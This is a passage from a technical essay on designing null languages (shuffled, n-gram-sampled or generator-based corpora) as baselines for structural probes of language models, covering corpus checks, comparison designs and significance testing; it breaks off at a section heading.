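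Absolute discounting, another of the three versions, subtracts a fixed amount, say 0.75, from every recorded count and gives the freed probability to a model with a shorter history. After a history that occurred once, the generator copies the next word from its source about a quarter of the time and otherwise draws from the shorter-history model, which may produce the same word. This shortens the copied runs, but rare n-grams lose most of their frequency. Lowering n is usually better, because the result still has a definite matching order.

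The null-trained model may also fail to learn the null language. Svete and colleagues trained transformers on 50,000 strings from random 6-gram models with eight symbols and measured the Kullback–Leibler divergence between each source and the trained model. When every history had its own arbitrary probabilities, the transformers had a divergence of 67, compared with 3 for the best counting method. When histories shared parameters, so that similar histories had similar continuations, the divergence was 4.6 for the transformers and 2.4 for the best counting method.

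An n-gram model of English probably lies between these cases. The words that follow "the old" resemble those that follow "the young", but the raw counts for a rare history are largely due to chance. If the null-trained model learns its n-grams badly, the baseline will be too low and the excess accuracy too large, which is the opposite of the error that copying causes.

### Rearranging the corpus with exact counts

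Biologists faced the same problem with DNA, RNA and proteins, and developed a method that preserves every n-gram count exactly. The stability of a folded RNA molecule depends on which base pairs lie next to each other, so a fair comparison sequence must have the same pairs of adjacent bases. Two conflicting papers from 1999 show how much this can matter. Seffens and Digby reported that messenger RNAs fold more stably than shuffled sequences. Workman and Krogh found no evidence of a difference in stability between messenger RNAs and random sequences with the same frequencies of adjacent pairs.

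*uShuffle* (Jiang, Anderson and colleagues, 2008) describes the method, which goes back to Altschul and Erickson (1985). It treats a sequence as a walk through a graph. To preserve the counts of all k-grams, the researcher creates a point for each distinct run of k−1 tokens and an arrow for each occurrence of a k-gram, from its first k−1 tokens to its last k−1. The original sequence is then an Eulerian path, a walk that uses every arrow exactly once. Any other Eulerian path with the same start and end gives a sequence with the same counts of k-grams and of all shorter runs.

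Take k = 2 and the eight-word sentence "she said he said she knew he knew". With k = 2 each point is a single word and each arrow is a bigram:

| Word | Arrows leading out |
|---|---|
| she | to "said", to "knew" |
| said | to "he", to "she" |
| he | to "said", to "knew" |
| knew | to "he" |

The walk must start at "she", end at "knew" and use all seven arrows. Choosing arrows at random can leave the walk stuck before it has used them all. For example, "she said she knew he knew" stops after five arrows because the only arrow out of "knew" has already been used, leaving "he said" and "said he" unused.

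The algorithm prevents this by choosing the last exits first. For each word except the final one, it selects the arrow that the walk will take on leaving that word for the last time. Anyone who follows these last exits from any word must eventually arrive at the final word, "knew". The algorithm then puts each word's other exits in random order ahead of its last exit and follows the lists. Here "she", "said" and "he" have two exits each, which makes eight combinations of last exits. Four of them lead to "knew" from everywhere:

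| Last exit from "she" | Last exit from "said" | Last exit from "he" | Resulting sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| knew | she | knew | she said he said she knew he knew (the original) |
| knew | she | said | she said he knew he said she knew |
| knew | he | knew | she said she knew he said he knew |
| said | he | knew | she knew he said she said he knew |

The other four combinations contain a loop. If the last exit from "said" leads to "he" and the last exit from "he" leads back to "said", the walk gets stuck as above.

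Every valid set of last exits belongs to the same number of Eulerian paths, so choosing uniformly among the valid sets makes every rearrangement equally likely. Altschul and Erickson found valid sets by trial and error. The uShuffle program uses a faster method by Wilson, which starts a random walk at each point in turn, erases any loop as soon as it forms, and stops when the walk joins the part of the graph already connected to the end. Jiang and colleagues tested the program on sequences of up to 16 million letters. On average, it took about 1.5 times as long as a plain shuffle when preserving bigrams and twice as long when preserving trigrams.

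All four sentences in the table are grammatical. They also have the same tree, because each pronoun attaches to the verb after it and each verb to the verb before it. Matching bigram counts exactly can therefore preserve the full hierarchy of a multi-clause sentence, at least where each clause starts right after the verb that governs it.

The walk breaks more structure when it runs through a whole corpus. If the corpus contains "the keys to the cabinet are old" and "the key to the cabinets is old", the walk may swap the words after "to the", which both sentences contain, to produce "the keys to the cabinets is old" and "the key to the cabinet are old". The swap leaves every bigram count unchanged, but both verbs now disagree with their subjects.

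A walk through the whole corpus preserves the number of sentences and their mean length, but not the distribution of lengths. At high k it also copies long passages, for the same reason an n-gram generator does. When k equals the length of the sequence, the only possible output is the original.

Such a walk also mixes the vocabulary of unrelated documents. *BiasAway*, a tool that generates comparison sequences for DNA analysis, can instead preserve local composition by shuffling within a sliding window, by default 100 bases wide and moved 50 bases at a time. For text, one could similarly shuffle each article separately. This would preserve topics, but a short article offers fewer alternative paths, so more of it would stay unchanged.

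### Shuffling blocks of words

A cruder method cuts each sentence into consecutive blocks of n words and puts the blocks in random order. It is common in shuffled pre-training, where researchers train language models on scrambled text. With blocks of three, an invented sentence divides as follows:

the old farmer | sold two brown | horses to neighbours

Swapping the first two blocks gives "sold two brown the old farmer horses to neighbours". The swap keeps the six bigrams inside the blocks, out of eight in the original, but only three of the seven trigrams. It removes "farmer sold" and "brown horses" and creates "brown the" and "farmer horses", which rarely or never occur in English.

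In long sentences, shuffling blocks of n words keeps about (n−m+1)/n of all runs of m words intact. Blocks of four thus preserve three quarters of the bigrams, half of the trigrams and a quarter of the 4-grams. The name "n-gram shuffling" can mislead, because the result doesn't match the target's n-gram frequencies, or even its bigram frequencies. Its matching order is therefore 1 whatever the block size.

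The method preserves the exact length and words of each sentence. "Farmer", "sold" and "horses" still occur together, so a model can learn that they are related, but not how. This may help structural probes, since words that share an edge in the tree are often related in meaning too. A bigram null would instead retain "farmer sold" at its English frequency but would often separate "farmer" from "horses".

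Shuffling blocks of words within each sentence changes short sentences less than long ones. With three-word blocks, a three-word sentence never changes, and a six-word sentence keeps its original order half the time. A corpus of conversation or children's stories would therefore retain much more grammar than newspaper text shuffled with the same block size.

### Averaging over a hidden variable

For an artificial target language, the researcher wrote the generating process and can remove one part of it. Suppose a global variable z₀, such as the topic of a text, influences every segment, and a local variable z₁, such as the type of sentence, applies to one segment. The tokens x depend on both. A flat null language retains z₁ and averages over z₀:

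P_null(x | z₁) = Σ P(z₀) P(x | z₀, z₁)

with the sum over all values of z₀. Each segment then makes its own draw, and the topic no longer connects them. Rohweder and colleagues define their flat source in this way.

The weights P(z₀) are right only if the two variables are independent. In their hierarchical source, z₁ depends on z₀, so some topics are more common than others among segments with a given z₁. The law of total probability then gives

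P(x | z₁) = Σ P(z₀ | z₁) P(x | z₀, z₁)

and a null language has the target's frequencies for each z₁ only if it uses these weights.

An invented example shows how large the error can be. Half of all texts are about finance and half are about rivers. Each segment is either a report or a description. Reports make up 90% of segments in finance texts and 10% in river texts. The word "loan" makes up 10% of tokens in finance reports, 2% in finance descriptions and none in river texts.

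| | Target | Null with weights P(z₀) | Null with weights P(z₀ given z₁) |
|---|---|---|---|
| "loan" in reports | 9% | 5% | 9% |
| "loan" in descriptions | 0.2% | 1% | 0.2% |
| "loan" overall | 4.6% | 3% | 4.6% |

If the weights are wrong, even the single-word frequencies differ, and a model trained on the null language would differ from the model under test for reasons unrelated to hierarchy.

Even with correct weights, the null language is guaranteed to match the target only within a segment. Neighbouring segments share a topic in the target but not in the null, so n-grams that cross a segment boundary will have different frequencies in the two languages. The local variables can also carry information about the topic. If the null copies the target's sequence of z₁ values, a run of reports still suggests a finance text, so the null keeps part of the link between segments that it was meant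 to remove.

This method requires a known generating process, which English lacks. A target language sampled from a grammar estimated from English can replace it. Jumelet and Zuidema (2023), in *Transparency at the Source*, learned a probabilistic context-free grammar with 2.5 million rules from 500,000 automatically parsed sentences from books. The grammar has 54,497 words and 718 hidden symbols, which subdivide 96 ordinary grammatical categories. It generates each sentence together with its tree, so the gold trees and the probabilities are both available.

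Such a grammar would also permit a bigram null that needs no sparse word counts. In a context-free grammar, each word depends only on the symbol directly above it. A Markov chain over those symbols that matches the target's frequencies for neighbouring symbol pairs would therefore reproduce its word-pair frequencies. The table of symbol pairs would have at most 718 × 718 entries, about half a million, so copying would not be a concern. The chain's output would be slightly less random than that of the strict bigram null, because the hidden symbols can carry some information from words before the previous one.

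Artificial targets also let researchers match the distance between linked tokens. Papadimitriou and Jurafsky built a language called NEST, in which every opening bracket has a matching closing bracket and pairs nest inside one another. Its counterpart, CROSS, has the same vocabulary and also closes every bracket, but the pairs may cross. They sampled the distances between paired brackets in CROSS from those observed in NEST. CROSS removes the nesting but keeps the long links between tokens, so it could isolate hierarchy more narrowly than an n-gram null, which removes both.

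### Sampling from a neural model with limited context

A neural network that reads only the previous n−1 tokens is also an n-gram model, but it computes its probabilities instead of looking them up in a table of counts. Similar histories share parameters, so the network can make sensible predictions after histories that occurred once or never. In the tree-grams of Das and colleagues, the horizon n sets the context length. The rank d sets the capacity and is the number of values in each token's vector.

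A tree-gram first turns each token in its window into a vector. It then combines some neighbouring vectors by multiplying them entry by entry and applying a matrix. Each round of this roughly halves the number of vectors, and the process repeats until two remain, which takes five rounds for n = 32. A second pass runs back down the tree and produces a probability for every possible next token. Das and colleagues trained these networks on TinyStories with horizons from 3 to 32 and ranks from 64 to 1,024, and used them to generate new corpora. The table gives the entropy of the generated text, converted to bits.

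| Horizon n | Rank d | Entropy (bits per token) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1,024 | 4.10 |
| 4 | 1,024 | 3.66 |
| 8 | 1,024 | 3.01 |
| 16 | 1,024 | 2.62 |
| 32 | 1,024 | 2.53 |
| 32 | 256 | 2.80 |
| 32 | 64 | 3.66 |

For comparison, a 12-layer GPT-2 with a context of 128 tokens reached a loss of 1.79 bits on the real stories. One sample at n = 3 contains "came to the war and be friends and her white dress". At n = 32, the characters in the stories still change names from one sentence to the next.

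The second and last rows have the same entropy but are very different languages, so entropy alone can't identify a suitable null. With n = 4 and a high rank, the network predicts well from a short context. With n = 32 and a low rank, it uses a long context but predicts poorly, and probably distorts the short n-grams too. A null language should be of the first kind, with the rank as high as the budget allows and the horizon set to the matching order.

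How closely a tree-gram reproduces the target's n-grams follows from its loss on target text:

loss − h_n = average divergence between the target's next-token probabilities and the tree-gram's, given the same n−1 tokens

Since the loss stayed close to the estimated h_n up to about n = 8, the probabilities must be close up to that length. At longer horizons the loss was clearly higher. The formula assumes that the histories come from real text, but during generation they come from the network's own output. Small errors can then shift the frequencies, so a researcher should still count the n-grams in the finished corpus.

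The network's tree shape is a weaker objection to using tree-grams as a control for hierarchy than it seems. If the network reproduced the target's probabilities perfectly, its architecture would not matter, because a table of counts from unlimited data would give the same probabilities. The output is also still a Markov chain of order n−1. Das and colleagues confirmed that mutual information in the generated text falls exponentially at distances beyond the horizon.

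The architecture matters where the fit is imperfect, because a tree-gram's errors may follow the way it groups tokens and so add some hierarchical regularity to the null. This effect should be small up to n = 8 and could grow after that. At n = 32, many whole sentences of a children's story fit into the window, so a null from any architecture would contain much of the target's grammar.

One way to test for such an effect is to generate null corpora from tree-grams with different groupings. Das and colleagues trained seven tree-grams, some of which merge tokens at the start of the window and others at the end, and all reached nearly the same loss overall. If probe accuracy were the same for models trained on null corpora from opposite groupings, the tree shape would be an unlikely cause. Another option is a transformer with the same short context, which has no built-in tree and generates text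 faster. Das and colleagues estimate that generating 529 million tokens on 64 processor cores takes an average of about 10 hours with a tree-gram and 5 hours with a transformer.

### Checks on the finished corpus

Inspecting the null corpus takes far less work than training a language model on it, so it makes sense to do that first. The obvious check is to compare its n-gram frequencies with those of the target, one order at a time. Jumelet and Zuidema ranked the n-grams of their generated corpus by frequency and correlated the ranks with those in the original text, for n from 1 to 4. They also correlated two halves of the original with each other, which shows how much agreement to expect when sampling noise is the only difference.

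Rank correlation ignores the size of the differences in n-gram frequency, so a divergence in bits is the better measure for a null language. Smoothing keeps the divergence finite when an n-gram is missing from one corpus. Up to the matching order, the divergence should be about as small as between two halves of the target corpus, and at the next order it should rise clearly. If it doesn't, the null has removed little that this measure can detect, and the matching order may be too high.

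Sentence lengths need to be compared separately. Jumelet and Zuidema found that their grammar produced too many short sentences. They considered discarding some to restore the original length distribution, but decided against it because the corpus would no longer have followed the grammar's probabilities. Selecting sentences by length in a null corpus likewise changes the n-gram frequencies. Generating sentences separately for each length avoids this selection, but it requires separate counts for each length and therefore more data.

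To measure copying, the researcher finds, for each position in the null corpus, the longest run of tokens that also occurs in the source. A suffix array, which is an index of all the endings of the source text, makes this search fast. Runs of n tokens are unavoidable because an unsmoothed generator takes every n-gram from the source. The figure to report is the share of tokens in much longer runs, perhaps 2n or more. Ordinary English also repeats itself, so the researcher should run the same search on a held-out part of the target corpus for comparison.

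The remaining check is for dependence that should have disappeared. The researcher trains a small model with a long context on part of the null corpus and measures its loss on the rest. In an n-gram null, tokens more than n−1 positions back should not improve the predictions. A block-shuffled corpus would fail this test, because the words already seen in a sentence help predict the others.

If a generator produced the null language, the researcher can also compute the lowest achievable loss. Das and colleagues did this by averaging the entropy of the generator's next-token probabilities over the text it produced. Apart from sampling noise, no model can achieve a lower loss on fresh text from the same generator. A null-trained model whose loss stays well above this minimum has not learned the null language, so its probe score would be too low a baseline.

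A low divergence and a correct loss do not rule out copying. A generator that reproduces whole pages of its source can still be a perfect Markov chain, because the last n−1 tokens fully determine each copied word and a longer context adds nothing. Only the search for long copied runs would catch this before the null-trained model learns from real English sentences.

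## Designing the comparison and scoring the difference

Training and scoring a structural probe both require a gold tree for every sentence. Treebanks, collections of annotated sentences, supply these trees for English, but most strings in a null language have no correct tree. For example, an annotator could not identify even the root of "mouse the old to sold", five words drawn at random. A researcher who has trained a model on such text must therefore choose which sentences to give the probe and what to train it to predict from them.

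There are four main designs, and they answer different questions.

| Design | Training text | Text the probe reads | Source of the correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared sentences | Target for one model, null for the other | Target sentences for both models | Gold trees |
| Own language | Target for one model, null for the other | Each model's own language | Gold trees for the target, random or transferred trees for the null |
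| One model | Target only | Target and null strings | Gold trees, where the strings have any |
| Two generators | Hierarchical source for one model, flat source for the other | Text from either source | Hidden variables recorded during generation |

### The same sentences for both models

When both models are probed on the same sentences, the null language serves only as training text, so it needs no trees. Vigneaux and colleagues used this design with the version of RoBERTa trained on scrambled sentences, fitting one probe at each stage of the model. *Masked Language Modeling and the Distributional Hypothesis* (2021) introduced the scrambled model and applied two kinds of probe to a set of such models. Parametric probes have their own weights and learn from labelled examples, while non-parametric probes take the answer directly from the model's predictions and so cannot learn the task themselves.

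English text differs from the null-trained model's training data, so the model's activations for it may be poor for reasons unrelated to trees. That would lower the null score and inflate the excess accuracy. *Masked Language Modeling and the Distributional Hypothesis* reports a related effect in fine-tuned models, which did better on shuffled test data when their fine-tuning data were also shuffled. A higher matching order reduces the problem because the null training data then contain more of the short sequences that occur in English.

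A second probe can help detect general damage to the activations. Agarwal and colleagues trained a control probe to recover the distance between two words' GloVe vectors, which are fixed vectors based on which words occur near each other. They used only pairs with the same part of speech, so that grammatical class could not help the probe. Its score depends on the quality of the activations but hardly on the tree. They used it to compare ordinary models, but it would suit a null-trained model too. If the null-trained model fell as far behind on GloVe distances as on UUAS, unfamiliar text would be a plausible cause of both gaps. The check is imperfect because an n-gram null also removes some of the word associations that GloVe captures.

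### Each model reads its own language

Testing each model on the language it was trained on avoids unfamiliar text, but the researcher must then supply trees for the null strings. One option is to draw a random tree for each string. The words then carry no information about the tree, so no probe can beat chance on new strings, whatever the null-trained model has learned. For strings of 20 words and trees drawn uniformly, chance is 10%. If we subtract those 10 points from the target score, the excess still includes nearly all of the score that comes from short-range statistics.

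Random trees are more useful as a test of memorisation, with the probe scored on its training strings. Scored this way, the probes in *Introducing Orthogonal Constraint in Structural Probes* reached weak correlations of 0.242 for distances and 0.206 for depths, compared with 0.843 and 0.856 for real dependency trees on new sentences. The paper suggests that distances were easier to fit than depths because the probe learns properties common to all trees. For example, if X is one edge from Y, and Y is one edge from Z, then X and Z must be two edges apart.

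A researcher can make random trees a harder baseline by giving them the same distribution of link distances as the target's gold trees. A probe could then recover about half of the edges by joining neighbours, as it can in English. *Probing for Constituency Structure in Neural Language Models* (2022) similarly used random labels whose frequencies approximated those of the real grammatical classes. One control task gave each word type a fixed label, and another did the same for each pair of word types. The paper describes the second task as inherently more complex because there are more pairs than words. A random baseline can therefore change with how the researcher assigns the labels, even if the model stays the same.

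Fixed random labels have another weakness. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) points out that the best solution to such a task is a lookup table with no trained parameters. The table returns the label that the word had in the training data, or the most common label if the word is new. In real grammar, a word's label can change with context, as when "love" is a noun in one sentence and a verb in the next. A probe's score on fixed random labels is therefore weak evidence of how it would handle a task in which context matters.

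The alternative to random trees is to keep the source sentence's tree. Suppose a researcher shuffles "the cat chased a mouse" into "mouse the chased a cat" and keeps the four original edges. The word classes show that both nouns attach to the verb, but nothing shows whether "the" belonged to "cat" or to "mouse". A reader with perfect English would find both noun edges and, on average, one of the two article edges, for a UUAS of 75%. The score on such strings measures how much of the tree the words determine without their order, and the best possible average is well below 100%.

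Carrying trees over only works if the words of each sentence stay together, as they do in block shuffling. It doesn't work for text sampled from an n-gram model, which has no source sentences, or for a rearrangement of the whole corpus, which scatters the words of each sentence over many others.

### One model reads both languages

The design that takes the fewest resources uses only one model. The researcher trains a probe on the model's activations for English sentences, then applies it to the activations for null strings. This tests whether the probe's output depends on structure in the text.

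A structural probe produces a tree for any string, even one without grammatical structure. Any set of points has a minimum spanning tree, so 20 random words yield 19 edges, just as a 20-word sentence does. Researchers can still compute the UUAS for nonce sentences, because replacing the content words leaves the gold tree intact. Ungrammatical strings have no gold tree, so they need another measure. One option is to train two probes on separate halves of the treebank and count how often they produce the same edges. If the overlap were almost as high on null strings as on English, much of it would have to come from something other than grammar, such as position or familiar word pairs.

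*Probe-Geometry Alignment* (2026) used a control of this kind for a different property, whether a language model has memorised a passage. It applied its GPT-2 Medium probes to 19 legal passages that the model had not memorised but that resembled memorised text in style. The probe at layer 21 classified 14.9% of this material as memorised. The probe at the embedding layer, before the model has used any context, classified 93.9% as memorised, so a high score there could have come from legal vocabulary alone.

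This design cannot show what short-range statistics contribute to the score on English, because the model was trained only on ordinary English and its activations for null strings still reflect that training.

### Two generators that differ in one level

The process that generates an artificial target language also supplies the correct answers. *Deep Latents, Long Memory* (2026) uses the random hierarchy model, in which each of v symbols can expand into any of m pairs of symbols, level after level, until the sentence has 2^L tokens. No pair belongs to two symbols, so each sentence has only one set of hidden symbols, which a researcher can recover by working upwards from the tokens.

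Random strings over the same alphabet usually cannot be parsed in this way. With 16 symbols and four rules each, 64 of the 256 possible pairs have a parent symbol. A string of eight random tokens needs seven such pairs to form a complete tree, which happens with probability (1/4)⁷, or about 1 in 16,000.

Tree distances would also be a poor probing task for this grammar. All sentences of the same length have the same tree shape, so the distance between two tokens depends only on their positions. A structural probe could do well on a null-trained model, and probably on an untrained one, without any information about the hidden symbols. The probe should predict the hidden symbols instead.

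If the two generators share a lower level, both languages have correct labels. In Rohweder and colleagues' hierarchical source, the global variable directly affects only the final token of each segment, so the flat source needs to change only those tokens. To ensure that the global variable mattered, Rohweder and colleagues discarded any randomly drawn source in which earlier segments reduced uncertainty about the final token by less than 0.08 nats (about 0.12 bits).

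Researchers could also probe models trained on such a pair of sources. They could test each model for the local variable on sequences from its own source. Similar scores would suggest that the flat-trained model had learned its language properly. To test for the global variable, they would have to give both models sequences from the hierarchical source, since the flat source has no such variable. The flat-trained model would probably score above chance, because the local variables are evidence about the global one and a probe might combine them even if the model had never learned to. The flat-trained model's score is therefore the baseline for the hierarchical model.

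This design isolates a single level of structure better than the others, but it works only for languages the researcher wrote, so applying the result to English requires a further argument.

### What to hold equal

The excess accuracy should reflect only the difference between the languages, so the models being compared need the same architecture, including the number of layers, the vector size and the way words are divided into tokens. The comparison by Vigneaux and colleagues doesn't fully meet this requirement. Their five models trained on ordinary text include BERT and GPT-2 but not RoBERTa, so differences in design and training data could account for part of the contrast with the scrambled RoBERTa.

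Both models also need the same number of training tokens. Matching them by loss would not work because the null language has a higher entropy rate, so a null-trained model that has learned everything it can will still have the higher loss.

Loss can also be a poor guide to activations early in training. In *Learning to Read Out*, He, Shen and colleagues (2026) trained three small models that differed only in how fast the output layer, which turns activations into word probabilities, learned. After 0.27 billion tokens, the model with the fastest output layer had a loss 1.20 nats lower than the middle one, but by the end of training their losses were within 0.06 nats. In a much larger model, Pythia-6.9B, a probe at training step 512 could identify almost perfectly whether the subject was singular or plural, while the model's own choice between "is" and "are" was still at chance. A researcher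 who compares two models after stopping their training early may therefore be measuring how quickly they learned rather than what they can learn.

The probes for the target and null models should be the same size. A more powerful probe can compensate for information that the model organises badly, which may raise the null score more than the target score. *Word Order Does Matter (And Shuffled Language Models Know It)* (2022) chose a bilinear probe for shuffled models partly for this reason, as the alternative added network layers that made it act more like a parser. Vigneaux and colleagues used 64 dimensions for every model and Agarwal and colleagues used 256 for their structural probes, so each study is internally consistent, but their scores are not directly comparable.

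The probes should also train on the same sentences with the same preprocessing. Agarwal and colleagues, for example, subtract each word's initial vector from its activation to reduce the influence of word meaning. If a researcher did this for only one of the two models, the excess would include the effect of the subtraction.

Overlap between training and test data is another risk. He and colleagues trained probes to recognise categories of meaning, such as words for animals, in the weights of a model's output layer. With a random split, variants of one word, such as "dog" and "Dog", could end up in both the training and test sets. When the researchers kept variants in the same set, the median final accuracy fell only from 87.4% to 84.1%, but accuracy for one category, with 24 tokens from 14 words, stayed at chance (50%). In a null-language experiment, the test sentences should be absent from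 both the target corpus and the source of the null corpus. Otherwise, if the generator copies long passages, the null-trained model could be trained on parts of the test.

The choice of layer alone can change the result. The memorisation study, *Probe-Geometry Alignment*, measured the same effect in a trained and an untrained copy of Pythia-70M. Averaged over layers, the effect was 0.323 in the trained model and 0.188 in the untrained one, so architecture alone accounted for almost three fifths of it. In the untrained model, the effect peaked at 0.327 in the first layer and fell to −0.042 in the sixth. Comparing the trained model's average with the untrained model's best layer would therefore show no excess, and looking only at the sixth layer could make the untrained baseline seem negligible.

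A reasonable rule is to choose the best layer for each model on a development set and report its score on a separate test set. Agarwal and colleagues chose layers by their scores on the Penn Treebank test set. This did less harm than it might have, because their main analysis used the probes on other sentences. The test score of a layer chosen this way is biased upwards. If 12 layers were equally good and their measured scores had independent errors with a standard deviation of 0.5 points, the highest score would be about 0.8 points too high on average. The bias cancels between two models only if their scores vary across layers in a similar way, so it helps to publish the scores for all layers.

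### Excess accuracy and the available range

Excess accuracy, the target-trained model's score minus the null-trained model's, ignores how much room for improvement the baseline leaves. A normalised score corrects for this:

normalised excess = (target − null) / (ceiling − null)

where the ceiling is the highest score anyone could achieve on the test. In an invented example, the target-trained model scores 80, the null-trained model scores 62, and the ceiling is 100. The excess is 18 points out of an available 38, or 47%.

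The ceiling is often uncertain because annotators disagree about some attachments and a linear probe may be unable to express every tree. With a ceiling of 90, the same two scores would give 64%. The normalised score also becomes unstable when the baseline is close to the ceiling. If the null scored 95 and the target 97, with a ceiling of 100, the normalised score would be 40%, but a one-point error in the target score would change it by 20 percentage points. Papers should therefore report the raw scores alongside the ratio.

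*On the Role of Pre-trained Language Models in Word Ordering* (2022) reports a structural probe score of 53.06 for BART, a model that reads a text and generates another, and 42.59 for a baseline with randomly initialised token embeddings. The paper interprets the 10.47-point gap as evidence that BART has considerable knowledge of dependency structure. If the ceiling is 100, the gap is 18% of the range between the baseline and the ceiling. By the same formula, ELMo's 17.2-point gain over its untrained layer is 43%. These percentages do not show that ELMo learned more, because the BART score is an average over all decoder layers and the ELMo score comes from one layer.

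Splitting the excess by link distance makes it easier to interpret. In the invented example, suppose that half of the gold edges join neighbours:

| Edges | Target-trained | Null-trained | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between neighbouring words | 95 | 92 | 3 |
| Between words farther apart | 65 | 32 | 33 |
| All edges | 80 | 62 | 18 |

Nearly all of the excess comes from the longer edges, as expected if the null language supplied local statistics but no hierarchy. An excess of 18 points at every distance would suggest a different explanation, perhaps that the null-trained model was worse in general. *Word Order Does Matter* analysed shuffled models this way, reporting their difference from the ordinary model at each dependency length. It hypothesised that shuffled models would match the ordinary one on adjacent words and fall further behind as the distance grew.

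Long edges are rare, which limits how finely a researcher can divide the score. Vigneaux and colleagues set a minimum of five gold edges for each combination of relation and distance. With five edges and a true accuracy of 50%, the standard error is about 22 percentage points. That may be acceptable when fitting a curve through many values, but a single value is weak evidence.

### Why one null corpus is not enough

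Two training runs of the same model on the same text give slightly different scores, because the initial weights and the order of the data are random. Suppose that the invented scores of 80 and 62 are averages over five runs each, with a standard deviation of 1.5 points in both groups. The standard error of the difference is

√(1.5²/5 + 1.5²/5) ≈ 0.95

which puts the 95% confidence interval at about 15.8 to 20.2 points. The standard error of the normalised excess is about 2 percentage points if the ceiling is known exactly.

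This calculation is valid for the null group only if each run uses a newly generated null corpus. A null corpus is a random sample from the null language, and its accidents affect every model trained on it. Suppose the standard deviation of 1.5 is made up of 1.2 points between corpora and 0.9 points between runs on one corpus (the squares add up to 1.5²). Five runs on a single corpus would then have a spread of only 0.9 points, which suggests a standard error of 0.9/√5, or 0.40. The true standard error would be

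√(1.2² + 0.9²/5) ≈ 1.27

because repeating the training does nothing to average out the accidents of the corpus. With five corpora and one run on each, it is 0.67. The cost in training time is the same, so the researcher should generate a new corpus for every run.

The target corpus does not need replacing in the same way if the claim is about models trained on that corpus. A claim about English in general would require several English corpora too.

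The choice of test sentences also adds uncertainty. In the shared-sentence design, both models process the same sentences, so the researcher can compute the difference for each sentence and resample those differences to estimate this uncertainty. Taking differences removes the variation that comes from some sentences being harder for both models.

### The smallest possible p-value

A p-value requires an explicit null hypothesis. Here it is that the target-trained model's score comes from the same distribution as the scores of the null-trained models. A simple test needs no assumption about the shape of that distribution. The researcher trains B null replicates and counts how many score at least as high as the target-trained model. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives the standard formula:

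p = (1 + number of null scores ≥ target score) / (B + 1)

If the null hypothesis is true, the target score is one of B + 1 scores from the same distribution, and each is equally likely to be the highest. The target therefore has a 1/(B + 1) chance of scoring highest, which is also the smallest possible p-value. Without the added 1, the p-value would be zero whenever the target scored highest, which a few replicates could not justify.

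With one target score and five null replicates, the smallest possible p-value is 1/6, or about 0.17, even if the target scores 18 points higher. Reaching 0.05 requires at least 19 replicates. Several target runs make the test more sensitive. There are 252 ways to divide ten scores into two groups of five, so if all five target scores are higher than all five null scores, the one-sided p-value is 1/252, or about 0.004.

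Testing every layer separately requires more replicates. The simplest correction for 12 tests divides the threshold of 0.05 by 12, and no layer can then pass with fewer than 239 replicates. An alternative is to compare the best layer of the target-trained model with the best layer of each null-trained model. This is a single test, so 19 replicates are enough, and it also accounts for the selection of the best layer.

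He and colleagues used two controls for their 35 word categories. For each category, they built 20 random sets of tokens with similar frequency, length and other surface properties, and trained a probe on each set. They also shuffled the category labels among tokens with similar properties 20 times. With B = 20, the smallest possible p-value was 1/21, or about 0.048, so a category could reach 0.05 only by beating all 20 replicates. The researchers treat the result as a check for confounds.

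Each category is a weak test on its own, but the 35 together give much stronger evidence. By training step 512, 33 of them exceeded the 95th percentile of both controls, and by step 1000 all 35 did. Chance alone would put about two above the 95th percentile of either control. However, the categories share a model and are not independent.

The same study used 200 replicates to test whether several measures of change in the output layer peaked at the same time, so the lowest possible p-value was 1/201, or about 0.005. Each null replicate shifted each measure in time by a random amount, which preserved its shape but broke its alignment with the others. Pythia-160M and Pythia-1B both had a p-value of 0.005, meaning that their measures were more closely aligned than those in any replicate. The p-value cannot show how large that difference was, so a researcher should always report its size as well.

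### One hundred random networks

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes its title from a neuroscience study in which a standard analysis of brain scans showed a dead salmon apparently responding to photographs of people. The paper argues that researchers who study neural networks run a similar risk, and proposes comparing every trained network with randomised copies. For two of its experiments, it reset all of BERT's weights to random values 100 times and trained the same probes on each copy, so the smallest possible p-value was 1/101, or about 0.0099.

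One experiment tested part-of-speech tagging, using a linear probe for each layer and 500 annotated sentences. The trained model did well compared with always guessing the most common tag, but only its middle layers were significantly better than the 100 random copies, and the differences were much smaller. In a second experiment, classifying film reviews as positive or negative, every layer of the trained model clearly beat random guessing, but none differed significantly from the random copies.

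The other layers may still contain grammatical information despite the part-of-speech result. The paper explains that much of this information is available from each word's identity and survives a pass through random layers. Structural probes may be less affected by this problem than taggers, since ELMo's bare word vectors scored below even the chain baseline.

The results also depend on what the researcher randomises. A third experiment used Pythia-160M to predict the latitude and longitude of places from their names. This time, the trained word vectors were kept and only the layers above them were randomised, again 100 times. The word vectors alone explained about 45% of the variation in location. The outputs of the random layers still explained about 38%, and the trained model's final layers explained clearly more than that. A researcher who compared the trained model with fully random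 networks would have credited the layers with information that was already in the word vectors.

Random networks take little compute because they need no training. The paper lists other controls that also take little compute, such as resetting a single block of the network or rotating the activations at random. Rotation would be useless for a structural probe that is retrained on the rotated activations. If a rotation R replaces each activation h with Rh, training can replace the probe's matrix B with BRᵀ, which gives exactly the same distances, so the score would not change.

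Null-trained models take much more compute, because 19 replicates require 19 full training runs, so small models are the realistic choice. In the output-layer experiment by He and colleagues, for instance, the models each had 31 million parameters and trained on 10 billion tokens.

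## Experiments with languages stripped of hierarchy

In *Masked Language Modeling and the Distributional Hypothesis* (2021), Sinha, Jia and colleagues trained RoBERTa, a refinement of BERT, on several scrambled versions of English. Some researchers at the time believed that models like BERT had rediscovered the steps of traditional language processing, including grammar. Sinha and colleagues suspected that the models mostly learned which words occur together, which can still be learned from scrambled text.

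Their target corpus was 16 gigabytes of books and English Wikipedia. The researchers made four null corpora by shuffling the words within each sentence in blocks of one, two, three or four words. To make blocks of n words, the program joined random runs of n words until no more runs fitted. It then shuffled the blocks together with the leftover words so that nothing stayed in its original place. With n = 4, a six-word sentence becomes one block and two single words. For a fifth null corpus, the researchers drew words independently according to their frequency in the whole corpus, treating names such as "New York" as single words.

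All the models had 125 million parameters and trained for 100,000 steps, with three runs per corpus. Each run took up to 72 hours on 64 GPUs, which explains why there were only three. The models trained on text shuffled in blocks of two, three or four words were each best at predicting text shuffled in blocks of the same length, so each had learned something specific to its own null language.

### Scores from the dependency probes

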